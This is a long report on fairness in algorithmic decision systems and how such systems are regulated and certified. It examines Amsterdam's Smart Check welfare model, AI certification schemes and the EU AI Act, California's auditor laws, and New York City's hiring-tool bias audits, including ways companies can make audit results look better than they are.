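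President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and since then enforcement in the United States has depended increasingly on private plaintiffs and the states. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact in August 2026, joining the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and other agencies (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The CFPB has also removed or narrowed three protections in the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over this change on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Theirs was the second suit against it (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). An executive order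 cannot repeal a statute, so a company that drops its fairness tests because federal agencies have stopped enforcing the doctrine could still lose in court.

Separate cutoffs for different groups carry a more direct legal risk. They can equalise true positive rates, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Robert Long favours them when the same error harms one group more. But they openly treat people differently because of a protected trait. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden American employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In Europe, such cutoffs would generally count as direct discrimination, which is much harder to justify than indirect discrimination. European law allows some positive action, but in *Kalanke* (1995) the European Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred equally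 qualified women in fields where they were underrepresented.

American lenders have had slightly more freedom because they can offer special credit programmes for underserved communities, but official support for these programmes has weakened too. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the CFPB withdrew its 2020 advice on how to set them up. Volkova's *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (2026) reports that seven agencies rescinded a 2022 statement encouraging them.

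Limits on using protected traits can also prevent calibration. In a variation on the coin example, Hedden removes the labels and supposes that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. Calibrated scores then have to be based on the room. Hedden would give up the ban on considering group membership before giving up calibration, but an American employer does not have that choice with a test score.

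### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to choose a metric for Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, and more than half of their investigations of applicants found nothing wrong. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing the model in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with errors. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not sex, nationality or age.

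Amsterdam decided to equalise the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged, which Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* calls the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations were the main harm and that every group should bear them equally.

| Metric | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch ÷ Dutch |
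|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |

The city's metric showed a 29% gap between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants, but among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. The metric understates the risk to blameless people in a group where more applications need investigation. Given the base rates these figures imply, blameless non-Dutch applicants would still have faced about 1.3 times the risk of blameless Dutch applicants if the metric had shown no gap.

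The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved Smart Check. The city also dropped some variables, including age, in response to comments from the Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council still did not approve the project, and in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that Smart Check threatened citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought no technical correction could make the system acceptable.

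The city then tested the model on about a year of past applications, without affecting the applicants. People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western ones, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few institutions do, and found that they showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

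To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the others, and they did the reverse among applications that had not. This weakened the link the model had learned between migration background and errors. The model then wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. De Zwart warned that the correction could also leave combined groups, such as migrant women, worse off without anyone noticing.

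In a live pilot in 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cutoff was too low for live applications, since over half of the training cases had needed investigation while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. That would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal.

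Chance may account for part of the gap. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the gap would be about 22%, yet a difference at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the true risks were equal. The actual numbers may have provided stronger or weaker evidence. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" claim that the model did not discriminate, and wanted about another year to improve it. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it hard to defend a pilot with such bias. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

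Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. According to the city's own analysis, their errors also fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. The city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists more equal treatment of groups as one of its advantages.

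## How third-party certification works

Amsterdam chose its own fairness metric and decided when the results were good enough. Under third-party certification, a standard settles some of those questions in advance, and an outside body checks whether a company or its system meets the standard. How much this constrains a lender depends on what the standard requires, and the main AI schemes largely leave the choice of fairness metric to the company or its assessor.

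### One label from start to finish

The Digital Trust Label is a Swiss seal for digital services such as apps and chatbots. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a Geneva foundation, began work on it in 2020 and launched it in January 2022, according to SGS's *Starting the Next Chapter for the Digital Trust Label* (2025). SGS, a large testing and inspection company, audited services for the label and now runs it.

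The first step in creating the Digital Trust Label was to write its standard. Experts led by the Swiss university EPFL spent two years on the 35 criteria in Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Criteria* (2023). Seven organisations, including the insurer AXA, Booking.com and the canton of Vaud, piloted them, according to Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Label*. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), which used the label to study how people react to such seals, divides the criteria into twelve on security, eight on data protection, nine on reliability and six on the fair treatment of users.

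In conventional certification, an accreditation body has to approve the certifier. Its assessors check the certifier's staff, procedures and safeguards against conflicts of interest. They also watch some of its audits and return periodically to reassess it. ISO and IEC publish separate requirements for bodies that certify products and bodies that certify management systems, so accreditation for one kind of work does not cover the other. The Swiss foundation set its own rules for auditors, who have to apply the criteria together with the foundation's interpretation guidelines and a code of practice.

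A company voluntarily applies to have one of its digital services certified. It discusses the scope with the auditors in a call, and SGS quotes a fixed price. People who later see the seal need to know which service the company chose, because a bank could submit its payments app and leave out the model that scores loan applicants. The seal would then not cover how the bank decides who gets a loan.

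The auditors check the service against each criterion and report how it performed. If they find faults, the company has to correct them, for example by rewriting its privacy policy. A label therefore shows that the company fixed the faults the auditors found, but not how many there were.

A separate committee of experts reviews the audit report before the company gets the label, so the auditors who worked with the client do not make the final decision. But the committee does not test the service again, so it is unlikely to notice a problem that the auditors never looked for. In 2022 the committee had three members, two of them from the same consulting firm.

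The label is valid for three years, with two further audits in that time. Each certificate carries a QR code to deter forgery. A lender could retrain its credit model the week after an audit, and customers would see the same label until the next audit.

The foundation handed the label over to SGS in January 2025, so the company that audits services for the label now also runs the scheme. The number of criteria had already increased to 43 in the version in force from June 2024, Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Criteria* (2024), mainly because the experts added some for generative AI. SGS's *Digital Trust Label Certification*, the company's page for prospective clients, still gives the number as 35.

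Three of the catalogue's 43 criteria deal directly with fairness. The provider must give all potential users non-discriminatory access, have policies for reviewing whether its systems are fair, and document its "best efforts" to keep personalised content from reinforcing harmful biases and stereotypes. Another criterion lets users ask for a person to review an automated decision, which could help someone whose loan application was wrongly refused. The catalogue does not specify a fairness metric, which groups to compare, or how large a difference between them is acceptable. The lender that approves 50% of group A and 32% of group B could show an auditor a sound policy for reviewing fairness. The auditor might also ask for the approval rates, depending on the interpretation guidelines and the auditor's own judgment.

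### Certifying a process or a result

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should establish, run and keep improving a system for managing its AI work. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, stress that it is not a technical specification for individual AI systems. The standard covers how a company manages AI, such as its policy for reviewing fairness, rather than what its models do, such as their approval rates.

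ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI could affect individuals and groups, and lists fairness as one possible objective. Suppose the lender measures its approval rates every month, discusses the 18-point gap at a management meeting, records why it accepts the gap and assigns someone to monitor it. An auditor could reasonably find that this process meets the standard, and the certificate would be accurate even though group B's approval rate was still 32%.

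Certifying a process has advantages over testing a product. A product test covers one version of a model on one set of data, while a company with a working process can notice when a recession or a new marketing campaign changes its model's results. But an applicant who wants to know whether the model treats her group fairly needs the test result.

The Austrian inspection company TÜV Austria offers a certificate that covers both. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), which describes the company's approach, called it the only commercial certificate at the time to assess the quality of the finished AI system as well as its development. The method has three parts:

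1. Define the range of cases in which the system will be used.
2. Set minimum levels of performance according to the risk.
3. Test the final model on independent random samples of those cases.

A lender could apply this to fairness by requiring a minimum true positive rate in each group. The sample would have to represent all loan applicants, not only past borrowers.

Two other schemes deal with products. IEEE CertifAIEd, from the engineering association IEEE, has separate sets of criteria for transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced it in 2025 and links certification to insurance. The standard treats bias as one of several harmful outputs, alongside offensive content and deception, that companies should guard against and have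 outsiders test for. This suits a customer-service agent that mostly produces conversation. An employer using an agent to screen job applicants would also need to know its selection rates.

The table adds the European Union's AI Act, which is a law and not a certification scheme but also requires an assessment.

| Scheme or law | What it covers | Who assesses | Demands on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
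| Digital Trust Label | One digital service | Outside auditor, then a committee | Non-discriminatory access, fairness policies, "best efforts" on personalised content |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Certification body | Assess effects on individuals and groups |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | An AI product | Outside assessor | Meet criteria on algorithmic bias |
| AIUC-1 | AI agents | Outside auditor and testers | Guard against and test for biased outputs |
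| EU AI Act | A high-risk AI system | Usually its maker | Examine data for bias that could lead to discrimination, and act on it |

None of the five prescribes a single metric and maximum gap for every system. This is partly sensible, because a limit that suits a lender would mean little for a chatbot. But someone must then choose the limit in each case, and that person may work for the company being assessed.

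### Trying to certify a real system

In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried to assess a real system with a certification catalogue. They chose RIOT, an art installation by Karen Palmer in which a webcam films a viewer's face. Software called EmoPy estimates whether the viewer is angry, afraid, calm or surprised, and the film changes in response. They mainly used a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, in which an assessor works through a long questionnaire. Its English edition is the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

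The assessor first describes the system and its life cycle, then rates the risk in six areas. Autischer and colleagues rated the risk as medium for fairness, reliability, data protection, and autonomy and control, and as low for transparency and for safety and security. They examined only fairness and reliability in detail. For each, the catalogue requires the assessor to set objectives, choose criteria for meeting them, describe the measures taken and judge whether they are enough. Finally, the assessor checks for conflicts between the areas.

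The system failed on both reliability and fairness. Its reliability could be certified if someone improved the testing and documentation. Its fairness was "not certifiable without significant further improvements", because the developers had defined neither fairness metrics nor the groups to compare. The developers had moved on to other work years earlier. The lead developer still answered questions, but some details were no longer clear, and nobody was maintaining the software or fixing its faults. In an ordinary certification, the company would correct such problems and try again.

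Autischer and colleagues found the catalogue thorough but slow to use, because some questions nearly repeated others and came with little guidance on how to answer them. More seriously, they criticized it for relying on documents and never directly addressing a system's code. This can help a company keep its code secret, but an assessor may end up judging how well the developers described their system. The researchers also considered two other catalogues but did not fully apply them. TÜV Austria had not published all of its catalogue, and the one by European public audit offices was shorter but required more expertise. The study therefore closely examined only one catalogue, using one old system that its developers had never meant to certify.

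In the 2026 follow-up, the same researchers rebuilt the software so they could repair it. Their copy of the original chose the right emotion out of four about 54% of the time, but it typically gave its choice a probability of only about 27%, barely above the 25% of a blind guess. The original documentation reported accuracy but not confidence, so a review of the documents would have missed this.

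The training photographs also had no record of sex, race or age. The researchers estimated these traits with another program, which carries the risks of any guess about people's groups, and added photographs from a third collection. They then trained a larger model that was right 68% of the time.

| Group | Accuracy of the improved model |
|---|---|
| Women / men | 69.8% / 66.2% |
| Caucasian / Asian / African-American | nearly 70% / 67% / 62% |
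| Under 70 / 70 and over | over 68% / 45.6% |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the new model met the catalogue's fairness requirements, despite a gap of more than 22 points between the oldest people and everyone else. They had found no more photographs of people over 70, and older people were not the installation's main audience. They disclosed the gap and wrote that it would have to be closed before the model could be certified for other uses. This judgment is defensible for an art installation, but it shows how much the catalogue leaves to the assessor. The researchers required overall accuracy of at least 60%, which the model would have missed on people over 70 alone, and set no limit on the gap between groups. They were also assessing their own work, as they acknowledge.

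### Makers that assess themselves

The European Union's AI Act classes many systems used in employment, credit, education and welfare as high-risk. The makers of these systems, which the Act calls providers, have to show that they meet its requirements. But most providers do not need an outside audit first, as Napolitano (2026) points out in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*.

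For these systems, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration that the system conforms, and adds the CE mark. In ISO/IEC terms this is a first-party declaration, but a customer could easily mistake the mark for third-party certification.

Biometric systems, including emotion recognition, are the main exception to self-assessment. If no official European standards are available for them, the Act requires an outside body to assess them. A system like the RIOT installation's would then need an outside assessment before it could be sold in the EU, while a lender's credit model, which may affect people far more, could be sold after its maker assessed it.

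Some systems are exempt from these duties. A provider may decide that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk because it only performs a narrow procedural task or does not significantly influence a human decision. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so the maker of a credit-scoring model could not claim it.

As adopted, the Act applied most of its high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026, the deadline that Autischer and colleagues give. The standards meant to help companies comply were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for employment, credit and similar uses to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A company planning its assessment should check current law before relying on the August 2026 date.

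Once the Official Journal of the EU cites a "harmonised" standard, authorities presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the parts of the EU's AI Act it covers. The two European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards through a joint committee. Their standard on quality management initially failed to win enough votes from national members and drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The Official Journal cited the standard on 14 October 2026, making it the first to give companies this presumption under the Act.

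CEN and CENELEC have considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but not as a harmonised one under the Act. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore has useful evidence of how it manages AI, but gets no presumption that its systems comply with the Act.

### The draft bias standard

The most important standard for fairness will be prEN 18283, on managing bias in AI systems. The Commission requested it to support the Act's data requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. The draft opened for public comment in October 2026, so it may still change.

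Napolitano, who writes as a critic of the current framework, describes what the draft would have providers do:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age.
2. Choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice.
3. Fix the tolerances before testing.
4. Record all this in a "bias profile" within the system's technical documentation.

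The draft also acknowledges that a system cannot satisfy every metric at once. It would require providers to test the data and the system's outputs, but would only recommend testing what happens to people afterwards.

Fixing the tolerance before the test prevents a company from measuring a gap of eight points and then declaring ten acceptable. It is less effective against a company that already knows its results. Developers usually test a model many times while building it, so a lender could learn that its true positive rates match across groups but its approval rates do not, and then choose equal opportunity for the official test. The lender might even believe its justification, since there are good arguments for equal opportunity in lending.

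The draft also requires providers to show that a system is acceptable, instead of presuming that it is until someone proves otherwise. Under this rule, a lender could fail even with no measured gap between groups. Suppose the lender chooses equal opportunity with a tolerance of five points, and its true positive rate is 80% in both groups. If those rates come from 500 creditworthy people in group A and 200 in group B, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −6.6 to +6.6 points. The lender would fail if it had to show with 95% confidence that the gap was under five points. With twice as many people in each group and the same rates, the interval would shrink to 4.6 points either way and the lender would pass. A company with little data on a minority would therefore have to collect more, whereas having little data helps a company pass if it fails only when a disparity is proven.

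*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the German standards body DIN, describes the draft as covering bias that the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system) do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". If a lender's specification accepts unequal approval rates as a result of accurate prediction, the lender could argue that the 18-point gap is not unwanted bias. Whether that argument would succeed depends on the final text and on the authorities, and equality law would apply in any case.

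Applicants would not see the bias profile, which would stay between the provider and the authorities. People have no right to learn in advance which metric a provider chose or how large a gap it accepts. Napolitano contrasts this with Facebook's delivery of job advertisements, which French and Dutch equality bodies found discriminatory after the campaign group Global Witness had investigated it from outside. Outsiders might want to see the lender's choice because a metric can understate the risk to blameless people, as Amsterdam's did, though publishing the profile would not settle whether the lender had chosen well.

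### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate who may assess AI systems but leave most of the content of the assessments unspecified.

SB 813 creates a class of approved assessors called "independent verification organizations". The state's Government Operations Agency will designate them and must publish the criteria and application requirements by 1 January 2028. Under the enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, handling of conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending an organisation or ending its designation, for instance after misleading reports or lapses in cybersecurity.

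This resembles accreditation, but applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, so two designated organisations could examine the same lender in different ways. *SB 813* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes an earlier version of the bill, under which a state commission would have written minimum standards for complying with the law and tougher ones for safety. The legislature dropped the commission and both sets of standards.

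Hiring a verification organisation is voluntary. One possible reason to do so is that a court may treat an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system.

AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. This is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must list the laws they audit against and any accreditations they hold, describe their procedures, and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the text.

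Unlike accreditation, registration does not require the agency to test an auditor's competence first. The law relies more on rules of conduct. A registered auditor may not have interests that would impair its independence, or audit a system that it helped to design. It may not assign anyone who had a significant role in the audited work at the client in the previous 12 months. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants can meet many of these duties by following their own profession's rules.

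After each audit, the auditor must give the client a signed report with the results, suggested remedies for any deficiencies, and a description of what the auditor could not examine. That description would be useful to a rejected loan applicant, who might learn from it that the auditor never saw the records of refused applications. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the client.

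Neither law requires an audit or mentions fairness, bias or discrimination. A fairness audit could still count as a covered audit if it examined controls that a company needs to comply with California's discrimination laws, and the auditor would then have to register. New York City, however, already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to MLex (2026).

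## What fairness audits have caught and missed

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, has the longest record to examine. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). It covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job candidates or choose employees for promotion. They must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, post a summary of the results on their websites, and tell candidates that they use the tool.

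### What the law asks for

Software falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases 60% of its decision on the software's score and 40% on a recruiter's rating therefore needs an audit, but an employer using the same software with the weights reversed does not.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio compares groups' selection rates if the tool picks candidates, or the share of each group that scored above the whole sample's median if the tool scores them. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

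An impact ratio based on the median score can be a poor guide to what happens to applicants. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 people, 130 men and 70 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.54.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.30 complies by publishing that figure, although the employer may still be breaking discrimination law. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that news coverage gave a different impression when the law took effect, with one outlet reporting that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist".

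### Few audits and weak enforcement

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and online profiles. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 with a posted audit and 13 with a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

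These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or might have paid for an audit and kept it private. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

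The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can investigate, but it has mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement, calling that enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had found one problem in 32 posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same 32. The staff also called the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department.

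The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly and, where appropriate, to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has also gained a larger budget, a Research and Analytics Division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. It advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Levine's autumn 2026 strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

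Stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 may get more employers to publish audits, but it cannot make them fix their tools, because the law does not require them to act on the results. The city may also have to rewrite the law's list of groups, because its categories come from the annual workforce reports that the EEOC proposed to end in July 2026.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours gathering the audits that employers, software vendors and auditors had posted by early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one position.

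In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold for flagging a disparity. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone. Wright and colleagues had found only 9 low ratios out of 386, but the two results are closer than they seem, because the reports in their study contained about 30 ratios each and a single low one is enough to put an audit in the 53%.

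Missing data make even the good results uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits lacked this information for most applicants. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 190 of 400 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.95. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them, women's selection rate would be 190 ÷ 500, or 38%, and the ratio would be 0.76. If it selected them all instead, the ratio would be 1.16.

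Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that disclosed the number of unknown applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios would have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely because it requires every unknown applicant to belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

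Readers often could not tell whose applicants an audit described. The law lets an auditor pool data from many employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Audits of HireVue software posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some underlying results. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify the job.

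### Fair on average, unfair job by job

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* found, using real screening decisions, that pooling can conceal large gaps. The study, presented in June 2026, covers 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Software from one vendor, pymetrics, screened them all. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. The study counted applicants who scored above 0.5 as recommended.

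Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was therefore 0.90, above 0.8. Pymetrics's own researchers had reached the same conclusion in an earlier analysis.

The new study then tested each position separately, leaving out those where too few applicants had stated their race. It counted a position as having an adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the hundreds of tests. About 82 of 772 positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and about 47 of 883 had one on Asian applicants. These positions attracted 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the software had recommended these applicants as often as it did the most favoured group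 for the same position, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have advanced.

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, compared the pattern to a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs but disfavours it for finance jobs (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). The table illustrates her example with invented numbers.

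| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 200 of 400 (50%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 360 of 600 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 320 of 600 (53%) | 0.95 |

An auditor who pooled the two jobs would report a ratio of 0.95, and a Black applicant for the finance job would have no way of knowing that the software recommended Black applicants for it two-thirds as often as White applicants. According to the study, the city's own example calculation appears to pool the data this way.

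The gaps arose even though pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each model. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers had inspected seven models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training. Their check was accurate, but it did not cover what the models later did with real applicants.

Only 40% of applicants in the study stated their race, which the researchers think led them to undercount the affected positions. They could not measure who would have done the jobs well, so they do not claim that any employer broke the law. Their data come from a single vendor that used games to assess applicants, and software that reads CVs may behave differently.

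Even a position-by-position audit would have missed how often applicants were rejected from every position they applied to. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, only about 3% would have been rejected all four times. The observed rate was also higher than the researchers' own baseline, which used the rejection rates of the actual positions. The vendor reused each applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so a poor performance carried over from one employer to the next, which an auditor cannot see by examining one employer's decisions.

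### How to get a good result from an unfair system

A provider can also calculate many results and publish the best one. Researchers have called this "fairness hacking" and "discrimination-hacking", by analogy with scientists who try many analyses until one is statistically significant. "Fairwashing" is a broader name for making a system look fairer than it is. In IT Finanzmagazin's *Fairwashing* (2026), Tobias Weitzel, who develops AI compliance tools, counts more than 70 fairness metrics. He cites Meding and Hagendorff's conclusion that practically any system will look fair by at least one metric.

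Local Law 144 closes off that route by prescribing the metric, but a provider has other choices to make.

An audit that compares many groups has to summarise the gaps between them. Weitzel describes a lender with applicants from 50 countries, which makes 1,225 pairs to compare. Suppose the lender approves 60% of applicants from each of 49 countries and 20% from the last. The largest gap is 40 percentage points, but only 49 of the pairs include the last country, so the average gap is 1.6 points.

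The provider may also benefit when an audit leaves out some groups. New York City's Local Law 144 does not require audits to cover age or disability. In 2023 the EEOC settled a case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. Such software can have impact ratios close to 1 in a New York audit if it rejects older men and women of every race equally often.

An audit's result also depends on the period it covers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the law lets an audit exclude particular periods as long as it discloses this. Take the employer described earlier, whose true selection rates are 40% and 30%. With 50 applicants from the smaller group, it would pass the four-fifths test by luck about 43% of the time. If it had that many applicants every quarter and could publish the best of four quarters, it would have about a 90% chance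 of a passing result. The audit would state which quarter it covered, but readers would not learn that the employer had looked at the other three.

Auditors have the most freedom when they use test data, which they may do if there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of the reports. Some auditors had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. About half of every group then scores above the median, so the impact ratios are near 1 regardless of how the tool scores real applicants.

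Finally, an employer can commission an honest audit and not publish it. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors told researchers about clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In the auditors' experience, many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. One employer in New York took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

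The law gives employers a reason to behave this way. The maximum penalty for failing to post an audit is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination suit that costs much more. Federal agencies have since retreated from such cases, but private plaintiffs still bring them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a Black job seeker who says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs is suing a large software vendor for race, age and disability discrimination. Dunham reports that the judge has ruled that the vendor can count as an employer under federal discrimination law.

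### Safeguards

The draft European standard on bias would make a provider choose its metrics and tolerances before testing. New York's experience suggests this is not enough, since the law there sets the metric but auditors can still choose the data. A fuller plan would also fix the groups, the period, the cutoff and the treatment of missing records before anyone sees a result.

The next safeguard is giving auditors access to the data and systems they need to test. Local Law 144 does not specify what an auditor must be allowed to see, and auditors have reported trouble getting the data they need. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider a secure connection through which an auditor can run any test on the working system without seeing the vendor's protected code. They also want audits to report gaps at many possible cutoff scores, because employers set different cutoffs. With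 live records of applicants and decisions, an auditor could check the cutoff each employer actually uses and would not need invented applicants.

Repeated audits help only if each one uses new data and readers can compare it with the previous one. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023. Some successors appeared to reuse data from the same period, so they could not have detected a change in the tool's behaviour. Employers or auditors had also posted new audits at the old web address, erasing the earlier results. The researchers recommend a public archive run by the enforcement agency, a version number for each tool, and a rule requiring employers to register an audit before using the tool.

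Auditors should also show how much missing data could change each ratio, and report selection rates for applicants whose race or sex is unknown. The researchers who studied pymetrics ask legislators to consider giving independent researchers a right to data, as the European Union has done for very large online platforms. Their study was possible only because pymetrics agreed to share its records and gave up any right to edit or block the findings.

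Gerchick and colleagues doubt that all ten of their recommendations together would be enough. A company could still seek out a lenient auditor, so the researchers also mention licensing or accreditation.

### Facebook's job advertisements

Some of the clearest findings have come from outsiders not hired by the company under scrutiny. The campaign group Global Witness investigated how Facebook's software chooses who sees job advertisements that do not target either sex. In France, women made up 93% of the people who saw advertisements for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw advertisements for mechanics, Napolitano reports. A 2021 study by Imana and colleagues, which *Applied and Filtered* (2026) summarises, had already shown that a platform's software can reproduce the gender divide between occupations whatever audience the advertiser selects.

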